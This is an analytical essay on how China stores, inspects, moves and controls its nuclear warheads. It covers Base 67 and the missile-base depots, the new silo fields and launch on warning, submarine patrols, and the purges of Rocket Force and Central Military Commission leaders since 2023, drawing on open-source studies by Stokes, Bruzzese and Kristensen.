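In normal times, China keeps most of its nuclear warheads in tunnels under the Qinling Mountains in Shaanxi province. They are in the custody of Base 67, the part of the Rocket Force known until 2017 as Base 22. A missile commander has missiles, launchers and trained crews, but normally few or no nuclear warheads. Lin Biao was in a similar position in 1969, when he could put missile crews on alert but would have needed help from people outside his command to arm their missiles.

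Much of what outsiders know about a warhead's route from those tunnels to a missile comes from two researchers. Mark Stokes published his reconstruction in March 2010 and added to it over the next three years. Matthew Bruzzese published a study in March 2026 for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre.

### Sources that avoid the word "warhead"

Both men worked from Chinese sources that avoid the word "warhead", so they had to learn which bland phrases the sources use instead. The most important is "equipment inspection". The warhead depots at the missile bases belong to "equipment inspection" regiments, and the engineers who check that warheads still work belong to the "Equipment Inspection Institute".

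PLA units also appear in public under five-digit numbers. Base 22, for example, was the 96401 Unit. The numbers conceal what a unit does, but they help researchers connect documents that each reveal a small detail. Stokes's notes to his chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume cite army newspaper stories about a railway company and a support battalion, a petition from retired soldiers, and letters about veterans' benefits on a city government's website.

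Stokes had spent three years in Beijing as a US defence attaché, helping to locate missile bases and command posts. Minnick (2010), in *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd*, reports that Stokes came across the warhead store while going through publications by the PLA and other government bodies. Stokes suggested that foreign arms control specialists had missed it partly because they met Chinese civilians and assumed that civilians controlled the stockpile. Lewis wrote that the story was not surprising but the detail was "jaw-dropping".

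The weakness of this method is that "equipment" is an ambiguous term. A regiment that inspects equipment may be looking after missiles or conventional warheads, and Stokes thinks some of these regiments probably do both. In *China's Nuclear Warhead Inventory*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2012) called his account of how the depots and missile brigades work together a hypothesis that needed more research.

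The existence of a central store is much more certain. According to Stokes, the missile force's own 2004 textbook refers explicitly to centralised warhead storage, and American intelligence had found signs of an earlier central store in Qinghai by 1971. The July 2026 survey by Kristensen and colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes Base 67 as the central storage complex, but the survey's table of missile units draws on earlier work by Stokes and by the institute that published Bruzzese's study, so it is not independent confirmation.

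### Inside the mountain

Stokes's 2010 paper describes two zones, Hongchuan and the Hongling Command Center, in Taibai County. He thinks Hongling is the watch centre for storing and moving warheads, under one of the base's deputy chiefs of staff, and that it probably shares a site with a storage tunnel. Outsiders don't know how many warheads are in the mountain or at the smaller depots elsewhere.

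Anyone who took over the store, including its own staff, would have many warheads but no missiles, and would need a missile brigade to join them to strike a distant target. They could still threaten to set off a warhead on site or hold the stockpile hostage. The guards, the base's own officers and any locks on the weapons would be the protection against that.

Warheads contain explosives, electronics and radioactive metal, all of which age, so they need continual testing. The Equipment Inspection Institute, a unit about the size of a regiment, tests them inside the complex. Its engineers work with the laboratories that designed the warheads, and in the past engineers from the base helped extend the service life of warheads for the DF-2, DF-4 and DF-5 missiles.

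These engineers may be the most dangerous insiders in the chain, because they understand a warhead's electronics and so have the best chance of bypassing a lock. The engineers at the 221 Factory posed the same problem in 1966. Unlike them, the institute's staff work in a store where other units control the tunnels and transport, so an engineer who wanted to steal a warhead would need accomplices.

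In 2006, Base 22 began hiring senior warhead designers and specialists from at least ten nuclear institutions. The contracts presumably made the warheads more reliable, but they also gave more outsiders some knowledge of the stockpile.

### On the railway

According to Cunningham, a warhead goes to a missile unit for mating only after the top leadership raises the alert level. One of Base 67's regiments then moves it to a smaller depot at one of the six missile bases. The Washington Times (2010), summarising Stokes's paper, reports that warheads travel by truck and train, and rarely by aircraft.

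Stokes says the regiment circulates warheads between the central store and the missile bases. If he is right, some warheads move in peacetime too, perhaps for inspection or training. A foreign government would then find it harder to interpret a warhead train as a sign of war. It would also mean that China regularly accepts the risks of transporting warheads, and that Cunningham's rule applies to issuing them for mating, not to every trip out of the central store.

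A warhead's security depends on fewer people during transport than at any other stage before it reaches a missile. The escort and its officers could in principle take it without help from the storage site or a missile brigade, but they might not get a complete warhead. Stokes and the Project 2049 Institute, which he directed, often refer to "warhead components", which suggests that a warhead may travel in parts. If the parts travel separately, a single stolen load would be of little use.

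### At the missile base

The Project 2049 Institute's *Bound to fail* (2011) describes one missile base in Hunan province, then numbered 55, with four missile brigades and five support regiments. One support regiment stored warhead components and missiles. Another carried them from the underground depot to the launch positions, and a third maintained the launch vehicles. The other two trained recruits and ran communications. An officer in charge of the warheads therefore did not control the trucks or launch vehicles needed to use them.

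According to an internal missile force account that Stokes cites, each base's depot keeps only a minimal number of warheads at any one time. He calculates that a depot has as many as 21 places to put them, because an inspection regiment runs at least three sites and each site can have up to seven smaller facilities. Across six bases that would be 126 possible hiding places, and an enemy could not assume that any of them was empty.

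The biggest gap in the published accounts is who commands these depots. Stokes wrote in 2012 that they were under the missile bases. If so, a missile base commander had authority over the brigades, the trucks and the depot, and was the lowest-ranking officer to command every part of a working weapon. The more recent table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Base 67 as responsible for the regional storage sites as well as the central one. If that responsibility includes command, nobody below the Rocket Force's headquarters commands both a missile and its warhead.

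The two descriptions may refer to different periods, since the 2017 reorganisation came between them. "Responsible" might also mean only that Base 67 sets the rules and trains the staff, while the local commander gives the orders. Base 22 was already training the missile bases' warhead units when Stokes wrote. Who gives the orders matters a great deal to a party worried about disloyal generals. Under local command, the only limits on a base commander's access to nuclear weapons would be the small number of warheads in his depot, the need for his subordinates and the political commissar to consent, and any locks.

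### At the brigade

Warheads don't seem to be part of a missile brigade's permanent equipment. In Stokes's model, a brigade has six launch battalions of two companies each, and each company has one launcher, for a total of 12. Other battalions in the brigade test the missiles and fit the warheads, usually in an underground facility that a separate battalion runs. The inspection regiment sends warheads there when the force moves to higher readiness, and perhaps occasionally for training.

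Mating a warhead to a missile gives the brigade a complete nuclear weapon. Before then, a launch crew that wanted to fire without orders would need help from the depot and from the battalion that fits warheads. Afterwards, it might need only the launch company and whoever holds the unlocking code, if the warhead requires one.

| Stage | Who holds the warhead | Who would have to help misuse it | What outsiders don't know |
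|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Base 67's storage staff | Storage staff and guards, and a missile brigade to deliver it | How many warheads are there |
| Inspection | Base 67's engineers, inside the store | Engineers, storage staff and guards, and a missile brigade | How much the engineers know about any locks |
| Transport | Base 67's transport regiment | The escort and its officers, and a missile brigade | Whether the warhead travels in parts |
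| Missile base depot | An equipment inspection unit | Depot staff, local transport troops and a brigade | Whether the missile base or Base 67 commands the depot |
| Brigade, before mating | Probably the brigade's underground facility | The facility's staff, the mating crew and a launch company | How often live warheads arrive for training |
| After mating | The launch unit | A launch company, and perhaps a code-holder | Who holds any codes |

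### How organisation does the work of a lock

China's custody system keeps a missile unusable by withholding its warhead, much as an electronic lock does by withholding a code. Releasing the warhead takes the cooperation of several groups with different jobs and different commanders. The system worked before China had good electronics, and it doesn't depend on a code that someone could guess or copy.

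Who the warhead units report to matters as much as how far they are from the missiles. Stokes writes that the warhead system answers to the CMC, especially its chairman and vice chairmen, and that it bypassed the General Staff. That would have mattered in 1969, when Lin's order went out through the General Staff. The CMC also has a dedicated communications network for managing warheads and directing nuclear strikes. If officers at the warhead store can use it to check an order with Beijing, they have a means of verification that the missile commanders of 1969 lacked. Stokes could not establish how Base 22's communications regiment fitted into this network.

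The reporting lines do meet below the CMC. Base 67 and the missile bases all belong to the Rocket Force, so its commander and political commissar are superior to both the warhead and missile units. Separate custody is therefore a strong defence against a rebellious brigade but a weaker one against the Rocket Force's own leaders. Only the CMC can stop them, either by countermanding their orders or by requiring its own confirmation before a warhead moves.

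The party also selects the staff carefully. Stokes calls the personnel standards "extraordinarily stringent" but does not describe the tests, so it is hard to judge how well they work. If the base follows the normal PLA pattern, plotters would also have to hide their plans from, or win over, commissars and party committees in several units.

Keeping few warheads at the missile bases limits the damage if these safeguards all fail. Suppose each of the six bases holds ten of China's roughly 620 warheads. A rebel who seized one base and its depot would have ten, less than 2% of the total. But an enemy who destroyed the central store in a surprise attack would leave China with at most 60 warheads.

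Experts disagree about whether central storage is meant mainly to keep control of warheads or to prevent accidents. Hans Kristensen told Minnick that it reflects China's nuclear policy and the CMC's interest in keeping control. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that American and Russian missiles on high alert could go off by mistake, while China's so-called nuclear missiles "are not nuclear in peacetime". Separate storage serves both purposes, so we can't tell from it which one China's leaders care about more. But preventing accidents would not require a store hundreds of kilometres away, since a locked bunker beside each brigade would also keep warheads off missiles. The distance makes more sense as a way to keep warheads from commanders or to hide them deep inside the country.

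### The reorganisation of 2017

Base 22 became Base 67 in 2017, a little over a year after the Second Artillery became the Rocket Force. The old base had separate units for storage, inspection, transport, training and communications. According to Bruzzese, the reorganisation concentrated people and functions at Hongchuan.

Concentrating the warheads lets engineers inspect them without moving them far, lets scarce specialists help one another, and makes it easier for commanders and party officials to supervise everyone.

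It may also make the separate units less independent. Soldiers who live and work together know each other and share senior officers and local quarrels. A split at Hongchuan like the one at the 221 Factory in 1966 could affect storage, inspection and transport at the same time. Nobody has reported any such trouble, and the main barrier, between Base 67 and the launch brigades, remained in place.

The reorganisation also shows that China's leaders still preferred central control of warheads in 2017. They made the custody system more centralised at a time when they could conveniently have given the missile bases larger stocks of warheads. The missile force was already changing its structure, and China by then had mobile missiles, fibre-optic communications and probably some kind of lock on its warheads. The reorganisation is weaker evidence of the leaders' preferences now, after several years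 of rapid growth in the arsenal.

### What the system costs

The most obvious drawback is that the system depends on one complex. Granite protects the warheads, but an enemy could try to trap them by destroying tunnel entrances, roads and railway lines. Stokes thinks China designed the system to survive a first strike with enough left to retaliate. Kristensen told Minnick that the depots at the missile bases partly make up for the central store's vulnerability, although there are few of them.

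The nuclear missile brigades at Korla, in Xinjiang, and at Jilin, in the north-east, are each about 2,000 kilometres from Taibai in a straight line. If the railway route were 3,000 kilometres and a train averaged 50 kilometres an hour, the trip would take two and a half days, not counting the time needed to unload the warhead and fit it to a missile. By comparison, Lin thought in October 1969 that he had two or three days before a Soviet attack. Brigades in Shaanxi and neighbouring provinces are much closer, so in a hurried dispersal they would arm their missiles well before the brigades at Korla and Jilin.

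Underground storage has also caused problems. At least one Base 22 study implied that the older tunnels needed upgrading for health reasons, according to Stokes's chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume. The veterans who blame radiation for their illnesses served in the 1960s and 1970s, many probably in Qinghai, so their legal claims are poor evidence about conditions at Hongchuan today. The complex has since added temperature and humidity controls, and by 2013 military engineers had been building in the surrounding mountains for 10 to 15 years.

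In 1991 the missile force's analysts complained of a shortage of expertise, and the outside contracts of 2006 suggest that the base had still not made it up. Bruzzese reports continuing difficulty in keeping skilled staff. The remoteness and secrecy that help hide warheads at Taibai may also make it an unattractive posting for engineers, who can't tell future employers much about their work.

The number of brigades in the missile force grew by about 35% between 2016 and 2021, but Bruzzese found no matching growth in the units that look after warheads. If those units had stayed the same size, the support for each brigade would have fallen by about a quarter. Many of the new brigades have conventional missiles, which need no nuclear warheads, so the growth in brigades overstates the growth in nuclear work. But inspection regiments that also handle conventional missiles would still have more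 to do.

In 2012 Stokes assumed at least 17 brigades when he estimated the number of nuclear warheads. The July 2026 table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists 34 of 45 brigades as having a nuclear role, though a few of their bases are still under construction. Over the same period, the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of the stockpile rose from about 240 warheads to about 620. If Base 67 had to distribute every warhead equally among the six missile bases, each base would have received about 40 in 2012 and would receive more than 100 now.

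Base 67 could cope with this in several ways, most of which would weaken control. It could keep more warheads at the missile bases in peacetime, which would shorten the journeys but put more warheads within a local commander's reach. It could recruit quickly, but might then select staff less carefully. It could also accept a slower dispersal and hope for a longer warning. Automating more of the storage and inspection work might help without these drawbacks, but would do little for transport.

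The mismatch could also mean that the stockpile has grown less than Washington thinks. In 2012 Stokes proposed checking estimates of China's warheads against its capacity to store and handle them, and the custody units have barely grown. Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see without extra assumptions about which launchers have warheads. But the check is rough, because a tunnel can hold more warheads without more soldiers to guard it, and the 35% figure stops in 2021, before much of the reported increase in warheads.

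## Are warheads now moving onto missiles, and what does that do to central control?

China has built about 350 new missile silos in the past few years, and the US government thinks more than 100 of them now contain missiles. If those missiles also carry warheads, launch crews would have working nuclear weapons without needing Base 67 to supply the warheads, and central control would depend on locks and the crews' loyalty. No public evidence shows that China keeps warheads on its land-based missiles in peacetime. The claim that its submarines carry warheads is also unconfirmed, though China has much more reason to keep them there.

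### The silos and what is in them

Three desert fields hold 320 of the new silos, all for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles: 120 at Yumen in Gansu province, 110 at Hami in Xinjiang, and 90 at a field in Inner Mongolia that analysts call Yulin. The other 30 are in mountains further east and are for the older liquid-fuel DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues describe the silos and the new bases for mobile missiles as the largest expansion of China's arsenal ever.

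The U.S. Department of Defense's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, released that December, says the PLA has "likely" put DF-31-class missiles in more than 100 silos across the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though crews could have loaded missiles when no satellite was overhead. They saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in April and May 2024, but these were too low to load a missile underneath. The covers probably hid repairs to silo lids, which U.S. intelligence had reported as faulty.

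Crews can lower a missile into its silo and fit the warhead later. At the three new fields, the brigade's own soldiers probably do this on site, according to Bruzzese's study. China could therefore fill every silo with missiles and still keep all the warheads in storage.

The size of the stockpile is a clue to where some warheads are meant to go. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. But they are counting warheads made for those missiles, which could still be stored in a tunnel. If 100 silos held armed missiles with one warhead each, those missiles would carry about 16% of a stockpile of 620.

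Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also estimates 620 warheads and thinks China may be deploying more of them. This estimate is hardly independent, since Kristensen also works on SIPRI's figures. SIPRI counts a warhead as deployed if it is at a base with operational forces, even if it is not on a missile.

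Warheads may be moving closer to the silos without going into them. Hami has two underground complexes, finished in 2022 and 2023, and workers have been tunnelling at Yumen since early 2025. Analysts have found no underground complex at Yulin. Kristensen and colleagues think the Hami and Yumen sites could be warhead stores, because desert heat, dust and floods would make climate-controlled storage necessary. Militarnyi's *China Builds Large-Scale Network to Protect Nuclear Launch Facilities* shows a March 2026 satellite image of what it calls weapons depots at Hami, but the image can't show whether they contain nuclear warheads.

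### Half an hour against two days

To launch on warning, China would have to detect an attack, decide to respond and fire within about half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The U.S. Department of Defense says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds, and the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack while the missiles are still thousands of kilometres away.

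Suppose that an incoming missile covers 11,000 kilometres in 30 minutes, and that sending the order and launching China's missiles takes seven. If the leaders act on the satellite alert alone, which arrives at minute four, they have 19 minutes to decide. If they wait for a radar to confirm the attack, and it detects the missile at 4,000 kilometres, the missile is about 11 minutes away and they have about four minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine closer to China would leave less time.

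Hami is about 1,500 kilometres in a straight line from the central warhead store at Taibai. If the railway route is 2,300 kilometres and the train averages 50 kilometres an hour, a warhead takes 46 hours to reach Hami, about 90 times as long as the attacking missile's flight.

A depot at the silo field would save the train journey, but fitting the warheads would still take time. Five crews that each needed three hours per missile would have the first missiles ready after three hours and all 110 after 66. The seven minutes, the number of crews and the three hours are invented, but any plausible figures would lead to the same conclusion.

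| Where Hami's warheads are when the attack begins | Time until the first missile is armed | Could it launch before impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Central store at Taibai | About two days, plus fitting | No |
| Depot at the silo field | A few hours | No |
| On the missiles | None | Yes, if leaders decide within 4 to 19 minutes |

Central storage works much better if leaders have weeks to prepare. In 1969, fear of a Soviet attack grew for two months before the October alert. In a crisis that long, leaders could order the warheads out on day 10, the first could reach Hami on day 12, and the whole field could be armed by day 15. The missiles could then launch on warning as quickly as if they had been armed for years.

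Kristensen and colleagues consider an attack with almost no warning unlikely. They also argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in China's mountain tunnels, so some missiles would survive to retaliate without being on alert. But a leader who relies on a long crisis for warning has to send the warheads out early enough to reach the missiles before an attack. That could look like preparation for a first strike, and an enemy might attack while the warheads were still on trains.

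### The evidence for launch on warning

China has most of the equipment it would need to launch on warning of an attack. It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, as well as ground radars. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the U.S. Department of Defense interprets as practice for launching from silos on warning. Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* mentions a similar test in September 2023.

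The Pentagon's 2024 report, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, describes drills called "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which a missile battalion stands ready to launch rapidly. It also says that some units are at heightened readiness while others keep their launchers, missiles and warheads apart. This suggests that the units at heightened readiness may have warheads on their missiles, but the report doesn't say so. Their warheads could instead be in nearby stores that the CMC controls.

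A drill in November 2021 is more troubling for central control. Officers running the exercise told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered his men to fire their missiles from their current position. He may have only brought forward a launch that had already been ordered, but if the battalion had no firing order, the drill was practice in launching without permission from above. It is unclear from the published account which was the case, or whether the missiles were nuclear.

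Kristensen and colleagues reply that none of this proves a more aggressive posture, citing a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by M. Taylor Fravel, Hiim and Trøan. China may simply want to be able to disperse its forces in a crisis and fire quickly, without necessarily firing first or on warning. For decades it has had silo missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an enemy destroyed them. The United States and Russia have long had early-warning systems and silo missiles that can launch before an attack lands, and both call this stabilising.

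The essay predates both the December 2024 test and the Pentagon's statement about loaded silos, so it doesn't account for either. Kristensen and colleagues knew of both and still thought China could keep its current strategy. They are right that rapid firing has other uses, since a force that survived a first attack would also want to launch before a second. But their argument shows only that keeping the current strategy is possible.

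The silos fit both interpretations. An enemy can photograph a silo and aim at it, so a missile inside is safest if it can launch before the attack arrives. But having many silos also protects the missiles without fast launching, because an attacker who can't tell which silos are loaded needs at least 320 warheads to hit every silo in the three fields once. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that China's main motive was fear that its forces would not survive American weapons designed to destroy them, and American missile defences. That fear could equally justify building many silos and loading only some of them, or keeping a smaller number of missiles on constant alert.

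*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* finds that China still follows a no-first-use policy in both doctrine and operations, even though it is probably adopting launch on warning. The government has not confirmed that it is adopting launch on warning, and the Arms Control Association says its November 2025 white paper falls short of doing so.

On this evidence, China is probably building the ability to launch on warning and practising its use. It is much less clear whether China keeps warheads on missiles in peacetime, because every drill and test so far is also consistent with a plan to arm the missiles during a crisis.

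### Who decides in a few minutes?

The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* says the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission must both agree before China puts nuclear weapons on alert or launches them. That is practical when a decision can take days, but two committees can't debate much in 19 minutes, let alone four, especially if the attack comes at night and some members are travelling.

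The leaders could agree in advance on how to respond if sensors report a large attack, or they could let Xi decide alone, which might seem natural under the chairman responsibility system. Either arrangement would keep the decision in Beijing, but the committees would lose most of their power to stop a mistake. The officers who interpret the satellite and radar data would gain influence, because the leaders' response would depend largely on whether those officers judged the alarm to be real.

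Separate storage has also protected China from errors in its own warning system. A false alarm can't cause a nuclear launch if the warheads are in a depot two days away. Once the warheads are on missiles, leaders have a few minutes to decide whether to launch, and launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. They can refuse to act on an unconfirmed warning, but if the attack is real, they may lose the missiles they were trying to protect by putting them on alert.

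Silos do have one advantage for central control, because Beijing can supervise a missile connected by cable more easily than one on a truck in a forest. According to Militarnyi, buried fibre-optic cables link the command posts at the Hami silo field to the launch sites, and analysts associate the field's towers and satellite antennas with the command system. An attack could cut those cables, but the purpose of launch on warning is to fire the missiles before that happens.

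### Submarines have to carry their warheads

China has six Type 094 missile submarines, all normally based on Hainan island in the far south. If war broke out while one was on patrol without warheads, it would have to return to a port that might have been destroyed and wait for warheads from a central store about 1,800 kilometres away. To be able to retaliate, a submarine therefore has to carry its warheads on patrol, which puts them in the navy's custody.

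A submarine on patrol with armed missiles carries the warheads, the missiles and the people who can fire them in one hull. Unlike a land brigade, the crew already has everything it needs to fire except the order and any code. Base 67 could send its own people on board to guard the warheads, but they would live among the crew for weeks, and Beijing could not send troops to help them if the crew mutinied.

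Each submarine has 12 launch tubes, so one patrol would carry 12 warheads, or 2% of the stockpile, if each missile had one. The newer JL-3 missile may be able to carry several. A patrol with 12 warheads, together with 100 armed silos, would put about 18% of China's warheads on missiles, not counting any armed mobile missiles.

It is uncertain whether the submarines carry armed missiles on patrol. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that they do, but the analysts could not confirm it. The Pentagon calls the voyages "deterrence patrols", which may imply that the missiles are armed, though US officials have not said so publicly. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a sailor on patrol promising that his unit would fire "without hesitation" when ordered, but a crew with unarmed missiles could have said the same. Other countries' navies reportedly track the submarines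 as if they were armed, but that would be a sensible precaution even if they were not.

Unlike Britain and France, China doesn't seem to insist on always having a submarine at sea. The Pentagon describes patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous", but satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six submarines in port or at the shipyard. A government that depended on armed patrols to survive a surprise attack probably wouldn't allow such a gap. China might still arm the patrols it does run. The private statements may well be true, but outsiders can't see the intelligence behind them.

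Lost communications are a worse problem at sea than on land, because no messenger can reach a submerged submarine. Its captain may not know whether Beijing has been destroyed or his antenna has failed. If he must wait for orders, the missiles are useless once the leadership is dead. If he has pre-delegated authority to fire, he could mistake a broken radio for an attack and start a nuclear war. Locking the missiles and keeping the code ashore would prevent that mistake, but would also make it more likely that he couldn't retaliate after a real attack.

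Chinese captains' instructions on this are unknown outside China. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile, probably a JL-2, that flew more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The test shows that the navy can fire a long-range missile from a submarine, but not how well the command system would work during a war, when an enemy would be trying to jam or destroy it.

Geography may push China to keep its submarines close to home. The JL-3 missile, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea. The Type 094 submarine is also noisy, so it would be easier to find in the open ocean. Kristensen and colleagues expect China to protect the submarines with ships and aircraft in the South China Sea or the Bohai, a nearly enclosed sea east of Beijing. Since May 2025, one submarine has occasionally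 docked at an older northern base where analysts had seen none for almost a decade. Staying near the coast should make communication and supervision easier, but it gives an enemy a smaller area to search.

### Bombers and missiles with two roles

Bombers let the party keep hold of its warheads for longer. The air force's nuclear unit, the 106th Brigade at Neixiang in Henan province, flies the H-6N, which carries a large ballistic missile under its body. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 20 of these aircraft with up to 20 missiles. Custodians can hold the warheads until shortly before take-off, and commanders can recall a bomber that hasn't yet fired. But a bomber without a warhead is as vulnerable to a surprise attack as an unarmed silo missile, and the base is hundreds of kilometres from the central store.

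The DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, is harder to manage. China has around 300 DF-26 launchers but perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them, and most of the missiles probably have conventional roles. Some sources say crews can switch between conventional and nuclear warheads quickly, possibly even after the missile is on its launcher. A brigade would need nuclear warheads nearby to use that ability in a fast-moving war. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that switching is so simple, because the nuclear role needs special equipment and trained people. One brigade, at Korla, reportedly has both roles.

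### How the party could control armed missiles

China could build warhead stores at the silo fields and leave the missiles unarmed until a crisis. The tunnels at Hami and Yumen may be intended for this. Depot staff would still hold the warheads separately from the launch crews, and the first missiles would be ready in hours instead of days. But the missiles could not launch on warning in a surprise attack, and local mutineers could capture both the depot and the silos. Having the depot's officers answer to Base 67 instead of the missile base would help guard against a mutiny.

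If the warheads are on the missiles, a coded lock would be the safeguard that could be released fastest. But if the only codes are in Beijing and an enemy destroys the city, crews can't launch the missiles in retaliation. Keeping copies at reserve command posts would solve that problem but let more people arm the weapons. Outsiders have mostly indirect evidence about China's existing locks, so they can't judge how much the country's leaders would trust those locks.

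Locks would also change what happens if the party leadership splits. Today a faction that wanted to use the arsenal would need the warhead store, the transport units and the missile brigades to obey it. If the warheads were already on missiles and locked with centrally held codes, the faction might need only the codes and the communications network. Locks protect the leadership well against a rebellious brigade, but they make control of a few offices in Beijing far more valuable in a power struggle.

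Custodians at the launch sites could make up for some of this. An officer from Base 67 could hold a second key, so that neither he nor the missile crew could fire alone. He would be a more independent check than the brigade's own political commissar because he would come from outside the brigade. But Base 67 already struggles to keep skilled staff, and it would need to cover every armed unit day and night. Custodians who spent years at a remote silo field might also come to trust the crews more than they trust their distant superiors.

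The leaders could limit all these risks by arming only some units. If they armed 20 of the 100 loaded silos, they could launch 20 missiles on warning of a surprise attack, while the other 80 warheads stayed in storage. An enemy who didn't know which silos were armed would have to worry about all of them. The leaders would give up most of their ability to retaliate quickly, and they would still run the full risk of launching the 20 armed missiles on a false alarm.

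Whether 20 would be enough depends on what the leaders think it takes to deter an enemy. Zhang quotes Mao telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. A leader who still thought that way could settle for a small alert force, but one who expected American missile defences to stop many of the warheads would want more.

The party would give up the least control by keeping a small alert force with locks and custodians. This would also fit the Pentagon's description of some units at higher readiness while others keep their warheads separate. Outsiders would find this arrangement the hardest to detect, since 20 armed silos look the same from above as 20 unarmed ones. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the leaders would release warheads for even that many silos in normal times, largely because of the purges.

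## Do the purges since 2023 show that party control works or that it is failing?

Since July 2023, the party has purged the first four commanders of the Rocket Force and five of the six officers who joined Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission (CMC) in 2022. No soldier is known to have resisted. But Xi had promoted most of these men, and several lasted only two or three years in their posts.

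### Four commanders in a row

On 31 July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, with Wang Houbin from the navy, and its political commissar, Xu Zhongbo, with Xu Xisheng from the air force. The official announcement did not explain why. As outsiders, the new leaders had no friends in the missile force to protect, but they also had little experience of nuclear missiles. The commander and the commissar are supposed to watch each other, so replacing both at once suggests that Xi thought this check had failed.

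A few days earlier, the department that buys the PLA's weapons had asked the public for tips about corrupt purchasing dating back to October 2017. That December nine senior officers lost their seats in the legislature, including Li and his predecessor, Zhou Yaning. In June 2024 the party expelled Wei Fenghe, the Rocket Force's first commander and later defence minister, and a month later the Central Committee confirmed Li's expulsion. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled Wang and eight other officers.

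Corruption in Rocket Force purchasing was one of the crackdown's first targets, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). The most alarming claims about the corruption's effects come from anonymous sources. In January 2024, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with US intelligence assessments, reported that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and that whole fields of silos had lids that would hamper a launch.

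The claim about water is hard to believe for the new silo fields, because their missiles use solid fuel. "Injected with water" is also a Chinese expression for something padded or faked, so the story may have begun as a figure of speech. The claim about the lids is more believable, since it fits the covers that Kristensen and colleagues saw at Yumen a few months later. But poor design can also cause bad lids, and Beijing has never confirmed the fault.

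A jammed silo lid can stop an authorised launch without creating any risk of an unauthorised one. Every silo brigade has a commissar and a party committee. If the reports are right, they either missed a defect across whole silo fields or kept quiet about it, which raises doubts about how well the party monitors its nuclear forces.

### Two of seven seats

The defence ministry announced on 24 January 2026 that Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed both from the state CMC. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that neither had yet formally lost his seat on the party CMC. For the next 24 days the state CMC had two members and the party CMC formally had four, although the two commissions are supposed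 to be a single body.

On 21 September the Politburo expelled both men from the party, as Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) announced. The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed 33 expulsions that the Politburo had already ordered. Sixteen of these, including Zhang's and Liu's, were military cases that the CMC had handled.

*33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 愛傳媒, lists posts held by the expelled officers, and none was in the Rocket Force. But Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) identifies one of the expelled civilians, Yu Jianfeng, as a former chairman of the China National Nuclear Corporation. The company's site in Gansu has plants for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the Pentagon believes China will use such plants to make material for warheads.

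The October meeting's Chinese communiqué names no new CMC members, so the commission still consists of Xi and one vice chairman, Zhang Shengmin. The meeting did put Zhang Shengmin on the Politburo, which had no military member after Zhang Youxia's fall (Huizhong Wu, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, Associated Press, 2026). James Char, a specialist on the Chinese military in Singapore, told The Straits Times that he did not expect the party to fill the empty seats until its congress in late 2027.

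The losses run along the whole upper part of the route that a nuclear order would take.

| Office | Its part in a nuclear order | Who has fallen since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CMC | Settles the plan and issues the order | Zhang Youxia, He Weidong, Li Shangfu, Miao Hua and Liu Zhenli, out of six officers appointed in 2022 |
| CMC General Office | Probably handles papers that need the chairman's approval | Two former directors, Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang |
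| Joint Staff Department | Provides staff for the command centre that passes the order on | Its chief, Liu Zhenli |
| Rocket Force headquarters | Sends the order to a missile base | Its first four commanders |

Other officers have taken over much of this work, but it is often unclear who they are. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that many senior posts seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders in August. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that in November observers had to identify the new theatre commanders from their insignia and where they sat at a meeting. Public announcements rarely mention officers as junior as those who run the warhead depots, so outsiders can't tell whether the purge has reached Base 67.

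### Did Zhang Youxia pass on nuclear secrets?

The day after the investigation became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zhang had been accused of leaking core technical data about China's nuclear weapons to the United States. Its unnamed sources, who were familiar with a closed briefing for senior officers, said some of the evidence came from Gu Jun, a former general manager of the China National Nuclear Corporation. HuffPost Greece repeated the allegation in August, alongside a claim that Zhang had sold promotions.

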